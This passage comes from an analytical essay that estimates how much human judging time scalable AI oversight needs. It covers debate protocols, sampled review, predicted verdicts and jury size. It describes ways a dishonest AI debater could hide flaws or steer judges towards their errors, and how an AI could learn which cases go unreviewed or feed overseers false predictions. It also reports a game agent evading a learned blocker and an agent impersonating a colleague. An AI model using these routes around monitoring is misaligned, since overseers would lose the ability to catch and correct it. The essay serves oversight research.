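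A constant number of answers can still be enormous. With K equal to 1, the published protocol tests the estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point, and its formula requires about 20 million answers. At ten minutes each, these would take more than three million hours. Constants in proofs are rarely the smallest possible, and a computer-checked version of this proof uses different ones. But even by ordinary polling arithmetic, estimating a share to within a sixth of a point with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 answers. A margin of five points takes fewer than 400, or about 64 hours, but the proof no longer applies at that margin. The theorem also guarantees only that the right side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require repeating the whole procedure about 65 times and taking the majority result.

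Brown-Cohen and colleagues would use these answers only in training. In deployment, the two AIs still debate, but nobody asks a person, so q is zero. Users accept the first AI's output unless the second objects. The reliability of that output then depends on how well the debaters learned to predict people's answers.

### Wrong answers to the decisive question

When one judge checks only one step, there are no other human answers to correct a mistake. In the best of the short-story experiments, judges were wrong 12% of the time, and a scheme that relies on one such verdict would be wrong about as often.

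A dishonest debater could make this worse by steering the dispute towards questions that people tend to get wrong. If people reliably misjudge one question in a thousand, an argument with a million steps might contain a thousand such questions, and the debater needs to exploit only one. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when people are wrong about some questions. Asking several people the same question helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if they share a misconception.

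Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, respond by restricting the AI to conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the human answers changed. They argue that this requirement is natural, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers isn't worth much. The restriction removes the need for a second debater. The AI commits to a list of the human answers it has assumed, and the judge checks a few of them against real people.

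The number of answers the judge must check depends on what share can be wrong without changing the conclusion. If that share is 1%, the judge needs to detect lists with more than 1% wrong. Checking 300 answers at random will turn up at least one error in such a list about 95% of the time. That takes 50 hours, which is longer than answering all 121 questions in the small tree but far less than the 14,800 hours for the tree with ten rounds of splitting. The actual protocols are more complicated because the AI must also prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, but in the most efficient of them the number of human answers is also inversely proportional to the share of wrong answers allowed.

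Chen and colleagues offer this as an alternative to debate because they doubt two of debate's assumptions, that both AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Their own method is limited because no single AI can efficiently convince a judge about every computation that depends on outside answers, as other researchers they cite have proved. If one wrong answer would overturn the result, the judge has to check them all.

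### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works only if Bob can find the faulty step. The theorems in the 2026 paper assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always can. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument that both sides know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in 2020.

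The standard example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and they repeat the process. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's chosen range contains a factor is one in a thousand. The judge checks a final claim that is almost certainly true and rules in favour of Alice.

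In this debate the judge reads very little, answers the question correctly, and still picks the wrong winner. Spending more time on that question would not change the result. To pick the right winner, the judge would have to examine the other branches, which would cancel the saving from following a single path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

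The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by having the first debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. For a change to a computer program, this means explaining how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The writing takes no judgment-hours because the AI does it, but some correct conclusions may have no such explanation of manageable length.

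Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, needs one human answer per debate and does not require the full explanation. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. At every level, she scores if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she named. A person answers a question at the last level, and the final score compares that answer with Bob's last estimate.

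Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, and his estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same one level down, he is off by one point. She gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, so training should discourage her from doing it. Bob needs more computing power than Alice for this, and the amount he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split. One factor in the formula is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

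However, Alice can lose with a correct argument. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support it. A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 100. The protocol may reject the chain even if every step is sound, and a developer who wants to use the result would need people to check it in some other way. To be sure of winning, Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion that comes up. The first published version of the theorem had an error in the definition of stability, and a corrected version appeared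 in July 2026.

Each prover-estimator debate uses one human answer, the fewest of any scheme that involves people. However, that answer is a yes or no and Bob's estimate is a probability, so a single debate is weak evidence of who was right. The guarantees apply only to average scores. With three subclaims per claim and four rounds of splitting, ρ is at most 3, and at that value an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/243, on a scale from −1 to 1. If scores vary by about half a point from debate to debate, it takes around 59,000 debates, or 9,800 hours of human answers, to distinguish that average from zero. With a ρ of 2, the average is 1/32 and about 1,000 debates are enough. A developer can collect that many answers during training, but someone who has to approve or stop a single action has only one debate to go on.

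### Subquestions on which experts disagree

All these counts depend on splitting a hard question into parts that a person can answer correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that this is possible for some of the most important questions in AI safety. Their example is a plan to have AI systems do the research on whether the next AI is safe to release. Somebody then has to judge that research, and one subquestion might be how much can be learned about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one that researchers trained to misbehave. Experts can disagree about this even after reading everything relevant, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions of the same kind.

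Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether that is true of safety research. If it is, q still rises, because one person's answer to a disputed subquestion settles little and a scheme would have to ask several people. If it isn't, extra answers add hours without making the verdict more reliable.

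Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A judge could examine any one of the papers, find nothing wrong with it, and still greatly underestimate the danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate and amplification have no satisfactory way to handle this.

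It also weakens the case for following a single path. An opponent who suspects a shared assumption has no faulty paper to point to. The dispute is about how the papers relate to one another, so the judge has to look at all ten to settle it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more easily. They would score the condensed version by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from it. The judge would have fewer papers to read, but a good score would show only that the new studies match the old conclusions, including any that rest on the false assumption.

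## Judging a random sample of decisions and predicting the rest

Even if each case needs only one human answer, the total number of answers depends on how many decisions an AI makes, N, and the share of them that people judge, f. For the most popular systems, N is now so large that people can judge only a tiny share of the decisions, and predicted verdicts have to cover nearly all the rest.

### How many decisions AI systems make

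ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRound, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. At ten minutes per answer, judging one day's answers would take about 417 million hours, or an eight-hour workday for 52 million people. The volume has probably grown since then. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

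Those prompts don't include the work that business customers send to models directly from their own software. Providers measure this traffic in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's models, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute for its models earlier in the year. Together they process about 68 trillion tokens a day. If an average decision uses 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, these customers' systems make almost seven billion decisions a day.

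Official counts exist for one narrower field. In the European Union, online platforms must file a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something a user has posted. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That is about 21 million decisions a day, including nine million made by software alone. Few of them would interest a lay judge. Most come from a few marketplaces, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a breakdown of the same data, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

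One billion decisions a day is a round figure for a large AI system. It is less than half the number of prompts ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025, and judging every decision would take 167 million hours a day.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind amplification, proposed a way to keep people in charge of a fast system while asking them about very few of its decisions. He calls it a "human in the counterfactual loop" because the AI acts on what a person would have said if asked.

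1. The AI considers an action, such as paying for a non-refundable flight.
2. A model predicts what a human judge would say about this action if the case came up for judgment.
3. The AI treats the predicted verdict as if it were a real one, and either buys the ticket or doesn't.
4. A computer flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
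5. On heads, a person receives the details and gives a real verdict, possibly long after the AI has acted. The developer uses the verdict to correct the predicting model.
6. On tails, nobody looks at the case.

The coin flip can also come before the prediction, as long as the model can't know the result.

Since the AI doesn't wait for the verdict, the judge can spend days on a case. Christiano notes that any group could replace the single person, and mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as an extreme example that would have some practical problems. A citizens' assembly could never vote on every flight a travel AI books, but it could discuss a few at length.

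Christiano's main reason for still asking people to judge some decisions is that the predicting model needs examples. A capable model could infer a lot from other evidence, just as someone who hears a colleague ask for care with some boxes knows the colleague wouldn't want them dropped. A weaker model would have to consult people regularly, although many similar systems could learn from the same verdicts. People also need practice, or they forget what they are supposed to be judging. Christiano considers this a weak constraint, because one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

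If such a system does something harmful, either the model predicted the verdict wrongly or a real judge would have allowed the action too. Better prediction does not prevent harm that the judges would have approved.

Developers usually train a model on examples collected in advance and then release it into a changing world, so good results in training may not last. Under Christiano's scheme, any live decision can become a training example, and a random choice made after the AI has acted determines which ones do. That choice must be unpredictable, because an AI that can't tell which cases people will judge can't behave differently on them. The judged cases are then a fair sample of all cases, and good average performance on them implies good average performance on the rest, apart from sampling error. Christiano thinks ordinary systems rarely need such a strict procedure. He values it mainly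 as reassurance that extreme cases can be handled by a nearly foolproof method that takes little human time.

In practice, it might be easier to predict which decisions people will judge than the argument assumes. If a company never shows judges cases with medical details, or only employs judges who read English, an AI could learn that nobody checks its work on medical questions or in Vietnamese. The sample would also contain no information about those cases, however many others people judged.

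If a system makes one billion decisions a day and 0.001% of them are sampled, people have to judge 10,000 cases a day. If one judge spends ten minutes giving one answer per case, this takes about 1,670 hours a day, or roughly 610,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 365 full-time employees. If each case needs five answers, as on a path through the tree with four rounds of splitting, it takes about 8,300 hours a day, which a large AI company could still afford to pay for.

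### What a random sample can detect

The useful size for a sample depends on how rare the failures are. If a share p of all decisions are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include none is

(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of decisions are failures, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs about 3/p randomly sampled cases. If 0.1% of decisions are failures, that is about 3,000 cases, or 500 hours of judging at ten minutes per case.

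N does not appear in this formula, so the same 3,000 cases are enough whether the AI makes a million decisions or a trillion, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. The travel company with a million recommendations a year would need to judge 0.3% of them. For a system that makes a billion decisions a day, 3,000 cases are 0.0003% of one day's decisions. A fixed rate of 0.001% would give the travel company only ten cases a year, which is too few.

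The number of decisions judges must review to find a failure rises quickly as failures become rarer. The following figures are for one billion decisions a day, judges who make no mistakes, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Share of decisions that fail | Failures per day | Cases needed | Judgment-hours | Days needed at 10,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 300 | 50 | 0.03 |
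| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 | 300 |

In every row, about 300,000 failures happen before the developer has a 95% chance of having seen one. This number depends only on the sampling rate, not on how common the failures are. If people judge one decision in 100,000, they see an average of one in every 100,000 failures. That may be tolerable for bad holiday recommendations, but not for fatal medical advice.

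A sample with no failures also doesn't rule out many failures overall. If people judge 3,000 cases and find nothing wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of decisions are failures. At a billion decisions a day, that still allows for almost a million daily failures.

Measuring how common a failure is takes many more cases than spotting one. To estimate a failure rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 384,000 cases and 64,000 hours.

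### False alarms

Real judges make mistakes, and wrongly flagging good cases matters most when failures are rare. In the best of the short-story experiments, people were wrong 12% of the time. Suppose lay judges wrongly flag 12% of good cases and miss 12% of failures. A sample of 3,000 cases with a failure rate of 0.1% contains about three failures. The judges flag two or three of them and about 360 good cases, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged cases is a failure.

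Someone then has to sort the flags. If a second judge looks at every flagged case and a third looks at whatever the second flags again, the extra work takes about 68 hours, a modest addition to the original 500. About seven cases are left, and two of them are real failures. Rechecking therefore loses about one of the three failures. It also can't clear a good decision that looks wrong to most people, such as a safe drug at an unusually high dose, because all three judges would probably flag it.

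Without the second look, the sample is almost useless for measuring rare failures. Judges with these error rates would flag 12% of cases if the AI never failed and 12.076% if it failed 0.1% of the time. The sample would need about 700,000 cases, or 117,000 hours of judging, for that difference to exceed the margin of error. The developer would also need to know the judges' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that judges stay equally alert throughout, but people tend to miss failures they rarely see.

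### Choosing the doubtful cases

People can save hours by judging the cases that the AI is most likely to have got wrong. Suppose 0.1% of decisions are failures and software can pick out 1% of decisions that contain half of the failures. One in 20 of those decisions is then a failure, so judging 60 of them, which takes ten hours, gives a 95% chance of finding one. The other half of the failures are spread across the remaining 99% of decisions, where the same chance of finding one requires judging nearly 6,000 cases, or about 990 hours. If these failures are of a kind that nobody has thought of, random sampling may be the only way to find them.

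Several groups tried selective review in medicine in 2026. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model read patients' records to work out when a new line of treatment had begun, and clinicians corrected some of its answers. When they reviewed the patients the model was least confident about, 77.7% of the remaining patients' records were entirely correct, compared with 70.1% when they reviewed patients at random. A more elaborate way of choosing patients required 28% less review than choosing them by the model's confidence.

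*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a smaller check on data that a model had extracted from clinical trial documents. Experts confirmed 35 of the model's 40 least confident answers and all 24 drawn at random from the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that the data were about as accurate as data extracted by two people working separately. But finding no errors in 24 answers rules out only error rates above about 12%, which is close to the error rate among the least confident answers.

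*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much human review an AI needs. The study ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and any answer below a chosen level would go to a clinician. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

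Sonnet 5's confidence was presumably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Random review would have taken more work for both systems. Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when setting the confidence level so that the result would hold up on new cases. By the same arithmetic, people would have had to review a little under half of all cases at random to reach 81%. Choosing the doubtful cases therefore saved around two fifths of the review for Sonnet 5 and a fifth for GPT-5.4.

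The researchers in that experiment assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of having clinicians review anything, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Lay judges might do worse. If they were right 70% of the time, as in the debates about COVID-19, they would add mistakes to any group of answers that the AI gets right more than 70% of the time.

These shares are also too high for a system that makes a billion decisions a day. Reviewing 29.6% of them would take 49 million hours daily. A sample of fixed size can reveal that a type of failure exists, and the developer can then retrain the AI. But the hours needed to correct individual mistakes grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

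The cutoff for human review can be based on cost instead of a reliability target. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the chance that a content moderation model is right, and weighs the cost of review against the cost of letting a mistake through. If the reviewer always catches the mistake, review is worthwhile when the chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of review. At the $5.40 per judgment implied by the short-story experiments, a $540 mistake justifies review when the chance of error is above 1%, while a $5 mistake never does because review costs more than the mistake.

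Overseers can use complaints instead of a model to choose which decisions to judge. European users challenged 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to heise online's *50 million times right*, which cites the European Commission. A random sample would rarely contain such a high share of errors. However, people complain only about decisions they notice and dislike, and those who gain from an AI's mistake have no reason to report it.

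### Training a model to imitate the judge

Predicted verdicts are useful only if a model can learn to make them from a realistic number of human judgments. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three simple video games. For the first four and a half hours of an AI player's training, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as hitting the bottom of the screen in Pong. A second model, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the researcher.

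In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the Blocker only cut the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in this game. The player could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the player learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The human overseer had probably never seen it do that, and the Blocker did not classify it as dangerous.

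Some of the trouble came from mistakes in the human labels. The researchers reviewed the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been. If lay judges make mistakes in 12% of cases, a model that imitates them could learn those mistakes, and an AI that benefits from the mistakes may find them.

Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time required. They multiply the time per judgment by the number of failures needed to train the model and by the number of cases a person must view to find one failure. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about four and a half hours. Once the player had learned to avoid most catastrophes, a person would have had to watch about 100,000 frames to see it attempt one. Collecting 120 examples would then have taken 110 days of nonstop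 watching.

Oversight by prediction therefore takes more of the judges' time as the AI improves. With ten-minute judgments and a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting 120 failures takes 120,000 cases and 20,000 hours of judging, or 12 days at 10,000 cases a day. With a failure rate of 0.001%, it takes 2 million hours. Current models can learn from far fewer examples than the small image classifier of 2017, and developers can produce failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. Saunders and colleagues suggested both remedies. But deliberate failures will resemble real ones only if someone has correctly guessed what the real ones look like.

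### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge cases without first learning from a particular group of people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compares language models with trained reviewers who were not experts, a group fairly close to lay judges. Both applied a written policy and were scored against specialists' answers, using a measure that combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that were right. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three language models did nearly as well as one human reviewer, coming within 1.8 and 0.6 points. A majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than one reviewer.

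Agreement between models may be weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models can make the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) found errors even where a panel of models agreed strongly. Its method gives each verdict a risk score based on how ambiguous the choice is, how far the judges' behaviour departs from what a statistical model predicts, and whether small changes to the input alter the verdict. People could then review the riskiest verdicts instead of only those the models disagree on.

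Debate can help a model judge work that is too hard for it to do itself. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after a debate than after hearing only one side, and the judge rejected good answers about as often in both cases. A single critique worked as well as a full exchange of rebuttals. If the same were true for people, human judges could read much shorter transcripts.

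Those judges were scored on whether they reached the right answer, not on how well they predicted what people would say. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments after reading a debate, while weaker AI models did not. A model that doesn't respond to arguments as people do can be a poor substitute for them, even if it is just as accurate. The public's view is the standard for questions about what is acceptable, so accuracy on those questions can only mean agreement with people.

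### Whether a well-predicted committee needs to meet

If models become very good at predicting human verdicts, it is unclear why people should keep giving them. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that can predict physical systems could predict the committee's decision and follow it without the members having to meet. The members would also be safer from manipulation, since there would be no meeting at which anyone could flatter or mislead them.

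The usual argument for still convening the committee is that predictions can only be checked against real verdicts. Values also change, so a model trained on opinions from 2026 might predict those opinions perfectly and still be wrong about what people will accept in 2030. And an AI trying to escape oversight could supply false predictions, which nobody would notice if the committee never met.

A harder objection is that the judgments the model is supposed to predict are inconsistent. People give different answers depending on how a question is framed, what they have just read and how long they have thought about it. They sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. On this view, an AI should learn a version of human values that holds up despite the inconsistency, and more meetings of an inconsistent committee won't supply it. Defenders of human input reply that better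 conditions, such as time to deliberate and a mix of backgrounds, would bring people closer to what they really value. Anyone who claims to have found the more consistent version still needs some way to show that people endorse it.

Both sides could accept that people should judge fewer cases as predictions improve, and the time needed to check the predictions gives some idea of the minimum. Even a perfect model of human values would disagree with real judges 12% of the time if the judges made random mistakes at that rate. To notice that disagreement has risen from 12% to 15%, a developer needs people to judge about 450 cases, which takes 75 hours. A single check across all decisions would miss drift that affects only one kind, such as advice about medicines or about divorce. Checking 100 kinds of decision every month would take 7,500 hours a month, less than a sixth of the time needed to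 judge 10,000 cases a day.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Sampling works by learning from failures, so it offers little protection against a failure that must not happen even once. If people judge 0.001% of acts, there is a 99.999% chance that nobody looks at a given harmful act. In Christiano's scheme, people may also judge an act long after the AI has carried it out. To have a 95% chance of judging a particular act in time to stop it, people would need to judge 95% of all acts before the AI carries them out.

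The predicted verdict is the only safeguard that operates in time to prevent harm. It is least reliable for acts unlike any the judges have seen, and the model making the prediction may have no examples of a disaster that has never happened. A 1-in-100,000 chance of being judged would also do little to deter an AI that had a single opportunity to do something harmful and permanent.

Many ordinary errors by AI agents also have lasting effects. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed tasks and found that restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of them. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended.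 Restoring the agent's memory would not undo the name change or the message.

For acts like these, a developer could set f to 1 and have a person judge every one before it happens. If one decision in 10,000 is hard to undo, a system that makes a billion decisions a day would send people 100,000 of them, and judging those would take about 16,700 hours a day with one judge each. That is ten times as many hours as the random sample takes, and the check protects only against acts that software can recognise in advance as irreversible.

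## Panel size and the hours that juries and citizens' assemblies could supply

Nearly all of these totals assume that one person judges each case. The hours rise in proportion to the number of judges, so whether a larger panel is worth the extra time depends on how many mistakes a majority vote corrects.

### What a majority vote adds

The basic result on majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Mistakes must also be independent, so that one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority vote among five people is more accurate than one among three, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

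If three judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Judges in the best of the short-story experiments were right 88% of the time. If three such judges err independently, all three are right 68.1% of the time and exactly two are right 27.9% of the time, so a majority vote is right 96.0% of the time. The same calculation gives 98.6% for five judges and 99.5% for seven.

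Most of the benefit of a larger panel comes from the first two extra judges. In 10,000 cases, a single judge makes 1,200 mistakes, a panel of three makes about 400 and a panel of five makes about 140. At ten minutes per judgment, going from one judge to three takes about four more hours of judging for each mistake avoided, and going from three to five takes about 13.

*More, better or different* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that weigh jurors' salaries against the cost of wrong decisions. At the $5.40 per judgment implied by the short-story experiments, two extra judges cost $10.80. Going from one judge to three is worth that expense if a mistake costs more than about $135, and going from three to five is worth it if a mistake costs more than about $425. On this basis, wrong advice about a visa might justify five judges, but a poor restaurant recommendation would not justify a panel.

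Less accurate judges need much larger panels. If each is right 70% of the time, as in the debates about COVID-19, it takes nine of them to do better than one judge who is right 88% of the time. If each is right less than 50% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right 41.3% of the time before they read a debate, and a majority of three such people would be right 37.1% of the time.

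The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. If the question is whether the public would accept what an AI did, the panel is a small opinion poll. Suppose 60% of people would accept an AI's decision to cancel a customer's booking during a storm. A majority of a random panel would accept it 68% of the time with five members and 75% of the time with 11. A panel needs about 65 people to match the public's majority view 95% of the time, so small panels are unreliable on questions that divide the public.

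### When judges share a mistake

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Judges who never meet and vote in secret can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, ways of thinking and surroundings (such as a noisy room) as common causes of error. In an AI debate, every panel member normally reads the same transcript.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what follows. They imagine an ideal reader who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, even the ideal reader may reach the wrong verdict. Let m be the probability that the evidence points the right way, and M the probability that a majority of the panel reads it as the ideal reader would.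 When jurors are equally good at reading all evidence, the panel's accuracy is

mM + (1 − m)(1 − M)

A larger panel raises M towards 100% but does not change m, so the panel's accuracy cannot exceed m. Suppose the arguments in 8% of debates would mislead even an ideal reader, which is close to the share Michael and colleagues estimated for their own questions. If a single judge is right 88% of the time, a panel of three is right 91.4% of the time and a panel of five 91.9%. In the misleading debates, the larger panel does worse because it is less likely to reach the right answer by misreading the transcript.

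An older model describes influence instead of evidence. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026) showed in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability. Even a correlation of 0.25 therefore means that each voter follows the leader half the time.

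The leader in a debate could be one persuasive argument. Suppose the argument is right 88% of the time and each judge has a 50% chance of adopting its conclusion without further thought. When the argument is wrong, each judge has only a 44% chance of being right, and a large panel is almost certain to be wrong. Accuracy peaks at 92.5% with five judges, then falls back towards the 88% of a single judge as the panel grows. By Karge's condition, a panel can approach certainty only if the correlation between judges is below about 0.19, which means that each judge follows the argument less than 43% of the time.

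The following figures compare the three situations for judges who are each right 88% of the time.

| Judges | Time per case | Independent mistakes | Misleading evidence in 8% of cases | 50% chance of following one argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 96.0% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 98.6% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 11 | 110 minutes | 99.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
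| Unlimited | – | 100% | 92.0% | 88.0% |

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of adding judges. If the evidence is misleading in 8% of cases, expanding a panel from three judges to five is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $2,300, up from $425.

Rechecking flagged cases loses the most value when judges all see the same evidence. Dietrich and List proved that even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because unanimity shows only which verdict the evidence favors. Suppose an AI fails in 0.1% of cases and the evidence is misleading in 8% of both good and bad ones. If an enormous panel unanimously flags a case, the chance that it is a real failure is only 1.1%. Second and third judges can sort out false alarms with little extra work when judges' mistakes are independent, but they achieve very little by rereading the same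 transcript.

Panels of AI models also make correlated errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number voting together would make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single model, for an error rate of 4% to 18% instead of 20%. A developer who replaces human judges with predicted verdicts from several models can't assume that the models will correct one another's errors.

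One remedy is to show each judge a different debate about the same case, perhaps with debaters from different developers. The AI systems do the extra writing, so this adds no judgment-hours. One clever sentence is then less likely to sway every judge, but the debates may still all rely on the same faulty medical trial or lack the same document.

### Why members of larger panels may try less

So far we have assumed that each judge is equally careful whatever the size of the panel. Economists doubt this because a judge who reads carefully does all of that work alone but shares the benefit of a correct verdict with everyone else.

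*A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) illustrates the argument with a numerical example, building on earlier work by Kaushik Mukhopadhaya. Every juror gets a payoff of 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one. Following the case closely lowers a juror's payoff by 0.1 and gives that juror a hint that is right 75% of the time. Inattentive jurors abstain, and a coin flip decides the verdict if there is a tie or nobody votes.

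A juror who decides alone should pay attention, because doing so raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%, which is worth more than the effort. In a jury, what a juror learns by paying attention matters only if the other votes are tied. Each juror therefore pays attention just often enough that the expected benefit equals the effort. In a jury of three, each juror pays attention 42% of the time and the verdict is right 71% of the time. In a jury of 12, those figures fall to about 10% and 69%. A lone juror is therefore more accurate than a jury of any larger size.

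This result depends on the details. Mukhopadhaya assumed that a verdict was worth nothing if no juror paid attention. That gives jurors more reason to make an effort, and accuracy then peaks at three jurors. Bag and colleagues also found equally plausible outcomes in which a few jurors make an effort and the rest make none. Accuracy then stays the same as the jury grows, but the scheme still has to pay the idle members.

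In the laboratory, people often try harder than the theory predicts. In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2017), groups of various sizes chose between two options, and each member could buy a hint before voting. When hints were unreliable, people bought more of them than was in their own interest, and larger groups generally did better. When hints were perfectly reliable, larger groups did worse because members left the buying to others. An AI debate is closer to an unreliable hint, so lay judges may be less tempted to leave the work to others than the theory predicts. However, judging a debate takes ten minutes of concentration, which is much more effort than the click needed to buy a hint.

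AI debaters might also reduce judges' effort by supplying them with information. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) analyses a lobbyist who does this for a committee. A certain amount of information stops any member from looking for more, and that amount is the same under every voting rule. The lobbyist supplies less only if doing so persuades the committee to enact bad policies more often. A fluent debater with plenty of sources could similarly leave judges with no reason to check anything, and changing the majority threshold would not fix that.

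Research on real juries favours larger groups. Florida Tech's summary, *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, reports that larger juries remember testimony more accurately, deliberate for longer and reach fewer wrong decisions, though they more often fail to reach agreement. A lone dissenter is also more likely to find an ally in a larger jury. However, these jurors talk to one another and have a defendant in front of them, so they have more reason to care about their decision than a judge working alone on the fortieth travel booking of the week.

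A scheme can weaken the incentive to free-ride by scoring every judge individually on some cases with known answers. A judge who guesses then risks a lower score even if the rest of the panel gets the case right.

### Calling more judges only when needed
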